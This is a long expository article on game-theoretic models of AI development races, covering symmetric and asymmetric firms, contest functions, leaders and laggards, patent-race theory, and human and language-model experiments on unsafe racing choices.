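# How differences between firms change game-theoretic predictions about AI races

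## The standard model of an AI race between identical firms

An AI race is a competition in which developers gain from reaching a capability or a market before their rivals. The competitors may be companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, or countries. The worry is that each competitor hurries, which makes a serious accident more likely. Since the mid-2010s, economists, political scientists and computer scientists have studied the problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In most of their models the competitors are identical, with the same technology, the same things to gain and lose, and the same opinion of the danger. The usual predictions are that firms cut corners on safety, that agreements to slow down tend to break, and that a firm that slows down alone achieves little.

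Real AI developers differ in ways that could change the predictions of a model with identical firms. Nvidia sells the chips that other developers buy, Google has a large advertising business to fall back on, and OpenAI and Anthropic rely mostly on income from their models. Some firms lead and others follow, and their chief executives disagree in public about how dangerous the technology is. The effect of each difference depends on where it enters the calculation, so this section describes the identical-firm case first, in some detail.

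### Games, best responses and equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes nearly the simplest game that still resembles an AI race. Two countries each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. One country will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking at most tasks. Being first is worth $A$ and being second is worth $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to $x$, which is below one half. If either accelerates,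 the extra danger lowers both countries' payoffs by $c$.

Take $A = 100$, $B = 20$, $x = 1/4$ and $c = 10$, purely for illustration. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival keeps the baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the baseline pace | 60 | 30 |
| Accelerate | 70 | 50 |

A best response is the action that pays a player most, given what the others do. In this table, accelerating is the best response whatever the rival does. AI companies sometimes announce best responses in advance. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing and safeguarding powerful models, that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions for doing so include publicly acknowledging the change and checking that it would not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. Fortune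 (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its action alone. The table's only equilibrium is for both countries to accelerate. Each then gets 50, although both would get 60 at the baseline pace, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If $c$ rises to 30, accelerating against a baseline rival yields 50, less than the 60 from staying at the baseline pace, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium too. Mutual acceleration remains one, because a country that holds back while its rival accelerates gets 10 instead of 30. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Abraham and colleagues put the border between the two cases at $(0.5 - x)(A - B) = c$, where the expected gain from jumping ahead equals the added danger. With the numbers above, the border is at $c = 20$.

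An externality is a cost or benefit of a player's action that falls on others, so the player ignores it. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two identical firms whose research may trigger a disaster that ends the profits of both. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, so that firm chooses the level of danger for both while ignoring the other's potential loss.

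Two firms' speeds are strategic complements if each firm has more to gain from going faster when its rival goes faster. In *Racing to Ruin*, a rival's progress never lowers the return to a firm's own progress and may raise it. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh give a real example from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

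Firms' speeds are strategic substitutes if one firm slowing down leads another to speed up, and strategic complements if it leads the other to slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that in a race between three evenly matched firms, speeds are complements when winning is worth more than three times what a loser keeps, and substitutes when it is worth less.

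### Two formulas for the chance of winning

The RAND game has two speeds and a single number $x$ for the slower country's chances. Models with a continuous choice of speed need a formula that turns effort into a probability of winning, and economists borrow it from the study of contests, a field that also covers lobbying, litigation and sport. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, review the candidates. The most common is the ratio form:

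$$p_i = \frac{x_i^a}{\sum_j x_j^a}$$

Here $x_i$ is firm $i$'s effort, for instance the computing power it uses for research. The exponent $a$ is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. If one of two firms uses twice as much computing power as the other, it wins with probability 2/3 when $a = 1$ and 4/5 when $a = 2$. As $a$ approaches zero, the two firms' chances become equal, and as $a$ grows without limit, the probability that the firm with the larger effort wins approaches 1.

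The logit form starts from arrival dates. If $T_i$ is the month in which firm $i$ reaches the goal, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\kappa T_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\kappa T_j}}$$

and $\kappa$ measures decisiveness per month. Each month of head start multiplies a firm's odds against any one rival by $e^{\kappa}$. Gan uses $\kappa = 0.075$, at which a month's lead improves the odds by about 8% and a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. A firm one year ahead of two level rivals wins with probability 55%, against one third if all three are level.

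In the ratio formula, a fixed advantage in computing power counts for less as the whole industry grows, because only proportions matter. The logit formula depends only on gaps in time, so a six-month lead is worth the same whether the goal is one year away or five. Neither formula comes from data on AI companies.

### What a firm maximises

Gan's race covers the takeoff period, which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research throughout the period. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. A larger research share brings the arrival date forward, but halving the share from 50% to 25% delays arrival only from 18 months to 22.1. This is because computing power doubles every six months, so the slower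 firm has more of it when it reaches each later stage.

The model represents danger as a hazard, a rate of catastrophe per month, which adds up over the period to a cumulative hazard $H$. The probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$, so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe. Safety knowledge grows with time and lowers the hazard at every later level of capability. A slower firm therefore has more safety knowledge when it reaches dangerous systems, but it also spends more months exposed to the systems it already has.

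Firm $n$'s payoff is then a product of three factors:

$$U_n = e^{-\bar{H}} \times e^{-rT_n} \times (\Pi p_n + B)$$

The first factor is the chance of survival, where $\bar{H}$ is the average of the firms' cumulative hazards. A catastrophe at any firm wipes out every firm's payoff. The second factor discounts money that arrives later, at a rate of $r$ per month. In the bracket, $B$ is the retained stake, which a firm keeps unless there is a catastrophe, even if a rival wins. The prize, $\Pi$, is what a firm gains on top of $B$ if it wins.

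### When a racing firm accepts another month

Let $V$, the value of a month, be the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if every firm takes one month longer. Suppose $N$ identical firms are level and one of them considers arriving slightly later. The gains and losses are per month of delay.

The delay reduces the firm's payoff in two ways. Discounting reduces it by a fraction $r$. The firm's chance of winning also falls by $\kappa p(1-p)$, which is $\kappa(N-1)/N^2$ when every firm starts from $p = 1/N$. Multiplying this fall by the prize $\Pi$ and dividing by the firm's expected winnings, $\Pi/N + B$, gives a proportional loss of $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, where $\pi = \Pi/(\Pi + NB)$ is the prize's share of everything at stake in the industry.

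Against these costs stands a gain in safety. Only one firm out of $N$ has slowed down, so the industry's cumulative hazard falls by $V/N$. The firm accepts the delay if $V/N$ is at least $r + \kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, or, after multiplying by $N$, if

$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Racing firms delay until the benefit of waiting longer equals the cost. Under a common rule, which limits every firm in the race, all firms arrive later together, so the hazard falls by the full $V$ and no firm's odds of winning change. The only remaining cost of delay is discounting, so the firms stop delaying where $V = r$.

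Gan's calibration has three firms, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, and a prize that makes up half of the industry's value. The racing hurdle comes to 8.3% a month, against 0.25% under the common rule. Of the 8.3%, discounting accounts for 0.25. Another 0.50 is the hazard externality, the part of the risk from a firm's speed that falls on others and that the firm ignores. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize. Since $V$ rises with the research share in this calibration, a higher hurdle means a faster race:

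| | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing firms | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three firms, prize awarded by lottery | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row sets the pace that maximises the firms' joint payoff. That payoff excludes losses to everyone else, so the public might well want an even slower pace. A rule that could delay arrival by at most 12 months would do far less, with a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

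These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 policy proposal that uses them "for the sake of example". Gan then assumed that racing firms put half of their computing power into research, and chose $\kappa$ to make the model reproduce that share. The 8.3% is the value of a month at that research share, and the contest looks so important because it has to account for whatever part of the share discounting and the externality cannot.

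If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7% a month. The common rule then lowers the risk to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the baseline. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of $\kappa$ makes a 50% research share an equilibrium. The direction of the result is more robust than its size. As long as $V$ rises with the research share, firms that ignore part of the hazard and compete for a prize go faster than they would if they acted together.

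### What the symmetric models predict

Corner-cutting means accepting more risk than a firm would without competition, to gain speed or capability. It appears in models with quite different assumptions, starting with the one Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) assume that developers imitate whoever is doing well instead of calculating carefully. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and the goal is near, unsafe work spreads whenever its chance of ending in disaster is below 78%. Between 33% and 78%, everybody would be better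 off working safely. Below 33%, the developers themselves gain from unsafe work, so in this model some corner-cutting does no collective harm.

Extra safety work does not cancel the incentive either. When Gan imposes a 25% safety share on every firm, racing firms raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Amodei (2026), who heads an AI company, describes similar pressure in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives and calls for slower gains in capability.

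The two hurdles make agreements fragile. At the common-rule pace, another month is worth 0.25% to a firm that needs 8.3% to accept it, so each signatory gains by speeding up again. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so it leaves the racing hurdle unchanged.

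This conclusion depends on Gan's assumption that firms choose one research share for the whole period and never react to each other, which removes any threat of retaliation. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow two identical firms to change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances steadily. The firms race if the danger of outrunning that knowledge is low. If the danger is high, the racing strategy is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety knowledge allows. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before the other responds. In a repeated version of the RAND game, the threat of permanent acceleration can also hold both firms to the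 baseline pace, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady progress is better for the firms in the meantime than mutual acceleration.

Unilateral restraint, in which one firm slows down without binding the others, fares worst in Gan's model. A firm that alone adopts the pace a common rule would set achieves about a quarter of the rule's reduction in risk, because its rivals keep running their own dangerous systems.

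### Where differences between firms enter

Both Abraham and colleagues and Gan list unequal competitors among the things their models leave out. Gan's payoff can accommodate many of them if each firm gets its own symbols. Write $w_n$ for the weight of firm $n$'s systems in the industry's total hazard, which is $1/N$ for identical firms. The point at which firm $n$ accepts another month becomes

$$w_n V_n = r_n + \kappa\,\frac{\Pi_n\, p_n (1 - p_n)}{\Pi_n\, p_n + B_n}$$

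On the left is the safety that the firm buys by waiting, and on the right is what the wait costs it.

| Difference between firms | What it alters |
|---|---|
| Capability: one firm starts ahead | The arrival date $T_n$, and through it the chance of winning $p_n$ |
| Stakes: one firm has more to win, or more to keep | The prize $\Pi_n$ and the retained stake $B_n$ |
| Confidence in its own safety | The hazard as the firm estimates it, and so $V_n$ |
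| Care: one firm's systems are more dangerous | The weight $w_n$ |
| Sources of income | The discount rate $r_n$, the retained stake, and a missing term for earnings before arrival |
| Giving models away to sell something else | The link between winning and gaining: $B_n$ may grow when models are cheap, whoever builds them |
| Open weights (publishing a model's learned parameters) and other leaks of knowledge | The gaps between arrival dates, which vanish in Gan's ideal case of instant publication, where firms slow to the common-rule pace |
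| What each firm knows about the others | No term of the payoff, but the best responses |

A company usually differs from its rivals in several of these rows at once, and the effects can work in opposite directions. A large retained stake lowers the right-hand side of the condition and gives a diversified company a reason to wait. But if its managers are convinced that their own systems are safe, they will think $V_n$ is small and may race as hard as a start-up with a single product.

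## Leaders, laggards and near ties

The leader in an AI race is the firm with the most capable technology, and a laggard is any firm behind it. Gan's three firms start level, so they have equal chances of winning and equal reasons to hurry. A head start changes those chances, and therefore how much safety each firm is willing to give up. Economists have studied unequal races since around 1980, mostly patent races. In most of their models, a near tie makes both sides try harder. A firm that has fallen behind gives up in some models and gambles in others.

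A capability lead is the gap between what two firms' systems can do today. A time lead is how long the laggard needs to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the leader scores 110 on a capability scale, while the laggard scores 100 and gains 10 points a year. The leader is then 10 points, or twelve months, ahead. If the laggard's pace rises to 40 points a year because AI has started to do AI research, the same 10-point gap is a lead of only three months. Neither kind of lead shows which firm is progressing faster. A laggard that gains 20 points a year while the leader gains 10 will draw level after one year, and is more likely to win if the goal is further away than that.

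### How a lead pays for safety

Gan measures leads in months, while *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) measures them in capability. In its small model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random, with equal likelihood, from between 0 and $\mu$. Each team then chooses its safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$, whatever precautions the losers took.

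Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, so $\mu$ measures how much capability counts compared with corner-cutting. If $\mu$ is 0.1, the weakest team can beat a careful rival of any strength by being reckless, but recklessness seldom changes the winner if $\mu$ is 10.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-\eta$. Armstrong and colleagues call $\eta$ enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success to be as bad as a disaster. In Gan's model, $\eta$ corresponds to the prize and $1-\eta$ to the retained stake.

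Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the laggard can still win by setting its own safety just below $s-\Delta$. Overtaking pays the laggard $s-\Delta$, the chance that its own AI works. Conceding pays $s(1-\eta)$, the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what the laggard keeps in that case. The laggard therefore overtakes if

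$$s-\Delta > s(1-\eta), \quad \text{which means} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{\eta}$$

The most safety that the leader can afford is $\Delta/\eta$, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, for example, a leader that took every precaution would lose. The laggard could win with a safety level of almost 0.6, for an expected payoff of almost 0.6, compared with 0.2 if it conceded. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.5. The laggard could then overtake it only by accepting a 90% chance of disaster, and the 10% chance of success would be worth the same to it as conceding. A lead of 0.8 would let the leader take every precaution. With a lead of 0.08, the leader's safety level can be only 0.1, and in an exact tie neither team takes any precautions.

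The laggard never wins in this equilibrium, but its distance from the leader determines how dangerous the winner is. Adding teams makes a close second more likely. If $\mu$ is 2 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

### Knowing where the rival stands

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less, starting with the case in which a team does not know even its own capability. They argue that AI developers in 2013 were in roughly this position, because they knew their resources but had little idea how hard the problem was. All $n$ teams then choose the same level of safety. Giving up a small amount $\varepsilon$ of safety raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $s\eta$. But the team also runs an extra risk $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases in which it would have won anyway.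 The gain and the loss balance at $s = \mu/(\eta n)$.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can relax and weak ones cannot. A team's safety equals its capability divided by $1+\eta(n-1)$, up to the maximum of 1. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu=1$, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
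| $\mu=2$, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $\mu=4$, enmity 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| $\mu=1$, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but private knowledge can be either safer or more dangerous than public knowledge. Under private knowledge, the danger comes from a weak team winning because its opponent is even weaker, and the chance that both are weak falls as $1/\mu^2$. Under public knowledge, the danger comes from two teams being close in capability, and the chance of that falls only as $1/\mu$. Private knowledge is therefore safer when capability matters a great deal.

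This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete, and a higher score raises a state's chance of winning according to the logit formula, with scores replacing arrival dates and $m$ measuring decisiveness. At $m=6$, a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and 0.5 gives 95%. As $m$ grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

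When firms publish their capabilities, some rivals learn that they are far apart and compete less, while others learn that they are close and drop their precautions to win. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In an example with $\mu=1.44$ and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge if $m$ is below about 6 and more dangerous if $m$ is above it.

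Near ties are dangerous only if a tiny advantage decides the race. Once luck plays a part, two closely matched states gain little by cutting precautions to get ahead of each other, and both quickly restore them. A state that knows only that it is weak expects to be well behind. A little luck hardly changes what it gains from recklessness, so the danger falls more slowly under private knowledge. The advantage of secrecy in this example is also limited at the other extreme. With unlimited decisiveness, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the chance of disaster at 49% under both private and public knowledge.

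Nobody has measured $m$ for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states think a race is decisive when they can predict progress well, as with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast the remaining work much better. The United States then greatly increased its spending on the bomb and went ahead with the first test, although some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows this pattern, public knowledge of who is ahead would be helpful early on and harmful near the end.

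They also match four historical races to the four combinations of small or large gaps with public or private knowledge. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, hoping to convince the United States that it was hopelessly behind. American officials believed that they were behind and built missiles as fast as they could. In 1961 they discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, while the United States had 40. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without setting off a race. The cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but one example of each combination is not enough to test the model. The missile case also fits poorly with the idea that a large gap calms a race, because a rich country sped up when it thought it was far behind.

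Emery-Xu and colleagues also extend the model so that the loser's precautions count towards overall safety. This is closer to the situation of AI companies, each of which runs its own dangerous systems. Both sides now have a reason to be careful, but they choose less safety because each state bears the full loss of speed from its own caution and gets only part of the benefit. This is the same hazard externality as before, now in a race that starts unequal. If winner and loser count equally and enmity is 0.9, two states that know nothing about their capabilities choose just 55% of the safety they would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered.

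### Why a laggard may drop out

In the models so far, a laggard has no reason to leave the race because staying in costs nothing. Patent-race theory instead assumes that staying in costs money. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studies two firms that pay for every month of research and become more likely to make a discovery as they gain experience. One firm alone would make a profit, but if both carried on until the discovery, both would make a loss.

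A short head start can decide such a race. In an invented example, the patent is worth 100 and a month of research costs 22. A firm's chance of discovery is 10% in its first month of research, 20% in its second and 30% in every later month. If both firms succeed in the same month, they draw lots for the patent. A firm without a rival has an expected profit of 5.4. Two firms that start together and never quit each have an expected loss of 12.2.

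Suppose one firm starts a month earlier. If neither ever quits, the leader can expect a further profit of 3.4 from the moment the laggard enters, and the laggard can expect a loss of 13.8. The leader has no reason to leave, whatever the laggard does. The laggard knows this and drops out at once, even though it would have a 41% chance of winning if both stayed.

A much shorter head start can have the same effect. Suppose the leader is only a day ahead, so that both firms would lose money by carrying on. The leader will still be the first to reach the level of experience at which staying until the end is profitable. The laggard would have to quit then, so it quits at the beginning to save money. Fudenberg and colleagues call this $\varepsilon$-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. It requires that firms cannot commit in advance to continuing at a loss,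 because a laggard that could do so might scare off the leader.

Other models of the period give a less extreme version of the same result. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) find that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on characteristics such as how much each firm values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future and how efficiently it makes progress. Harris and Vickers (1987) add technological uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty* and find that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap narrows. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) reach the same conclusion for a two-stage race.

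Effort in these models means spending on research, which endangers nobody. If research also creates a hazard, discouraged laggards are good for safety, because the leader no longer has to outrun anyone. A laggard that catches up makes both firms go faster. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches the same conclusion about near ties by quite different reasoning. However, the discouragement argument is weaker in one respect for AI companies, because a laggard may be able to cover the cost of its research by selling its current AI models, in which case the threat of a loss does not drive it out of the race.

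### Leapfrogging and long shots

In the 1983 model, laggards drop out because the leader can be sure of staying ahead in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways for a laggard to leapfrog the leader, meaning to become the favourite rather than just win by luck.

In some races, research happens in stages, and a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can start to develop the product. A laggard that makes this invention first takes the lead, however much experience its rival has gained in the first stage. The hope of doing so can keep the laggard in the race, although it may give up as soon as the leader passes the first stage. In AI, a new training method might be such an invention if rivals cannot copy it quickly.

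Leapfrogging can also result from delayed information. If firms observe each other's research only after a while, a laggard can increase its effort and pass the leader before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks to zero, a tiny head start again becomes enough to win. Unreleased AI models could create such delays. With either form of leapfrogging, firms compete hard when they are nearly level, and the laggard quits if the gap becomes large enough.

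*Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a race in which a follower can choose a risky move that may bring it level with the leader or set it back. A follower that is not too far behind stays in the race to try this move, while one further behind gives up. If the results of the risky move vary no more than those of ordinary research, the follower quits as soon as it falls even slightly behind, as in the 1983 model.

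In this model, a firm that gambles risks its own progress. An AI company takes this kind of risk when it puts its whole research budget into an unproven idea, and its investors bear the loss if the idea fails. Releasing a system before anyone understands it is a different kind of risk, because other people may bear the loss.

### When a laggard deploys too early

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states developing a military technology that could endanger everyone if deployed too early. Each state's knowledge rises by chance from level 1 to level 3, where it can use the technology without risk. Before that, it can wait or deploy a version that might win the competition at once. The most powerful version a state can build is also the one it understands least. In one example, deploying a version at the limit of a state's knowledge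 causes a disaster 11% of the time, while deploying a version one level lower causes a disaster 1% of the time.

Consider first two states that are level at the middle stage. If both wait for mastery, each will lose half the time, which costs it $\eta/2$ on average if losing costs $\eta$ and a disaster costs 1. Deploying the cautious version ends the race with some probability $q$ and causes a disaster with probability $\delta$. It spares the state an expected loss of $q\eta/2$ and adds an expected loss of $\delta$. The state therefore deploys if

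$$\eta q > 2\delta$$

When $\delta$ is 1%, the border is at $\eta q = 0.02$. Below it, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no disaster.

A laggard at level 1 has no cautious version of the technology. It can build the same basic technology as a state at level 2, but it runs an 11% risk instead of 1%. Just above the border where tied states start to deploy, the laggard in an unequal race still waits, so an unequal race is safer than a tie. If enmity is high and the basic technology works well enough, the laggard deploys too. A tie is then safer, because a laggard that catches up can switch to a safer version.

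Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race. Runners who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, and a runner who is hopelessly behind accepts defeat. The runner most likely to cheat is slightly ahead of that one and can win only by taking a short cut.

*Racing to the Precipice* differs from the later model in what a laggard gains by catching up. Armstrong and colleagues treat capability and safety as separate, so a stronger laggard only puts more pressure on the leader. In the later model, knowledge increases both capability and safety. That model fits better if AI companies learn how to control systems mainly by building them. But if safety research competes with capability research for people and computing power, a laggard could catch up without learning much about safety, and a near tie would be as dangerous as the older model predicts.

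A small safety improvement can also backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard can hold back if deploying at the limit of its knowledge carries a disaster risk of about 17% to 20%. Below 17%, both states deploy at their limits whenever they can. Lowering that risk from 18% to 16% would therefore increase the overall danger, although a much larger reduction would decrease it.

### An experiment with people

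In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, reported how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, each person playing a company. In every round both chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The choices also earned small sums:

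| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Choose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Choose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Only a winner could then suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

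The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected less Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected participants' attitude to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to influence how often they played Unsafe, but found no relationship. Participants in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often, in 64% of the analysed decisions.

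The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers designed after these failures. It covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onwards. They estimated how the odds of choosing Unsafe varied with the previous moves and the players' positions. The clearest pattern concerned the rival. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, position also mattered:

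| Change in the previous round | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe instead of Safe | 0.607 | 0.002 |
| Player was one step further ahead, after both chose Safe | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| Difference in the position effect if the player had chosen Unsafe | +0.466 | 0.011 |

A coefficient of 0.607 would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%. Under the position coefficient, being one step further behind would raise a 50% chance to 57%. A player falls a whole step behind only after choosing Safe while the opponent chooses Unsafe for at least two rounds.

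The evidence for the position effect is weak. The p-value is just under 0.05, and it rises to 0.113 without each player's first move. The sign reverses after a player's own Unsafe move. If the rival had played Safe, the coefficients add up to +0.17, so players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis that estimates one position effect for all situations finds no clear link, on average, between falling behind and unsafe play (coefficient 0.065, standard error 0.067).

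A player's position is also hard to separate from the history of play in this game. Both players advance at least one step each round, and only choosing Unsafe adds another half step. A player is therefore behind exactly when the rival has chosen Unsafe more often. Someone who takes risks after falling behind might be afraid of losing or might be responding to the rival's earlier moves. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their coefficients are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

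The rules gave laggards a further reason to choose Unsafe, since it paid more in every round and a player who went on to lose never faced the setback. Participants also could not leave the race or save money by trying less hard, so the experiment can show whether people who are behind take risks, but not whether they would rather give up.

### The same race with language models

A month later, a larger team that included both researchers had language models play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 420 sequences of play from seven models with 340 from the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

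These averages hide differences in how the populations played. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's next choice and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The rival's previous move carried 48% of the weight in predicting people's choices but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, while the gap between the players carried 14% for people and 44% for GPT-5-nano. Claude Opus 5 followed the stated risk, almost always choosing Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

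In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead and in 33% when it was last, which seems to support the idea that laggards gamble. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, the order reversed, with 63% for leaders and 50% for those in last place. The researchers suspect that this happened because playing Unsafe often puts a model in the lead. Position made almost no difference for the related GPT-5.4-nano.

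It is unclear whether the models understood the game. The team tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven in the study. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Larger models may do much better. Even if they do, the study is weak evidence of how people or companies behave when they fall behind. The team also recomputed the human results from the same data and got almost the same coefficients (−0.295 instead of −0.296 for position), which confirms the arithmetic but does not replicate the experiment.

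### Giving up or gambling

Patent-race theory predicts that a laggard tries less hard than the leader. In the human experiment, laggards tried harder than leaders when both players had just played Safe. After an Unsafe move, leaders were more likely to play Unsafe again, which fits the theory but could also be habit. The incentives differ too. A laggard in a patent race can save money by dropping out, whereas in the experiment the fast option also paid more in every round.

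Gan's condition for accepting another month shows how one difference between firms could produce either behaviour. One of the costs in that condition is the chance of winning that a firm loses by waiting. With Gan's decisiveness of 0.075 per month, a month's delay costs a firm this share of everything it expects to receive:

| Chance of winning | Retained stake is a third of the prize, as in Gan's calibration | No retained stake |
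|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| 33% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 7.4% |

In the middle column, the pressure to hurry is greatest for a firm with a one-in-three chance of winning and fades for firms far ahead or far behind. In the right-hand column, it keeps growing as the firm falls further behind. If a firm keeps nothing when it loses, its expected payoff depends entirely on its chance of winning, so a drop from 10% to 9% cuts that payoff by a tenth. The same drop matters much less to a firm that would keep a large stake after losing.

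The participants in the experiment were closer to the right-hand column. In a nine-round race, a loser kept about 5 to 17 units, compared with a prize of 100. Gan's formula covers only small changes in speed, so it leaves out the cost of staying in the race and the all-or-nothing gambles in *Hail Mary Pass*. Within those limits, the size of the gap alone does not determine whether a laggard slows down or takes more risk. A laggard with a profitable business to protect has reason to slow down at a gap that would make a company with no other business hurry more than ever.

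## Firms that weigh winning against catastrophe differently

A firm with a profitable business to protect will accept less risk for the same chance of winning than a rival without one. Whether its caution makes anyone safer depends on whose systems can cause the catastrophe. In some models, the least careful firm determines everyone's risk, and the cautious firm ends up as reckless as its rival. In others, only the winner's precautions matter, so a careful firm can lower the risk by winning.

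### When the least careful firm sets the risk

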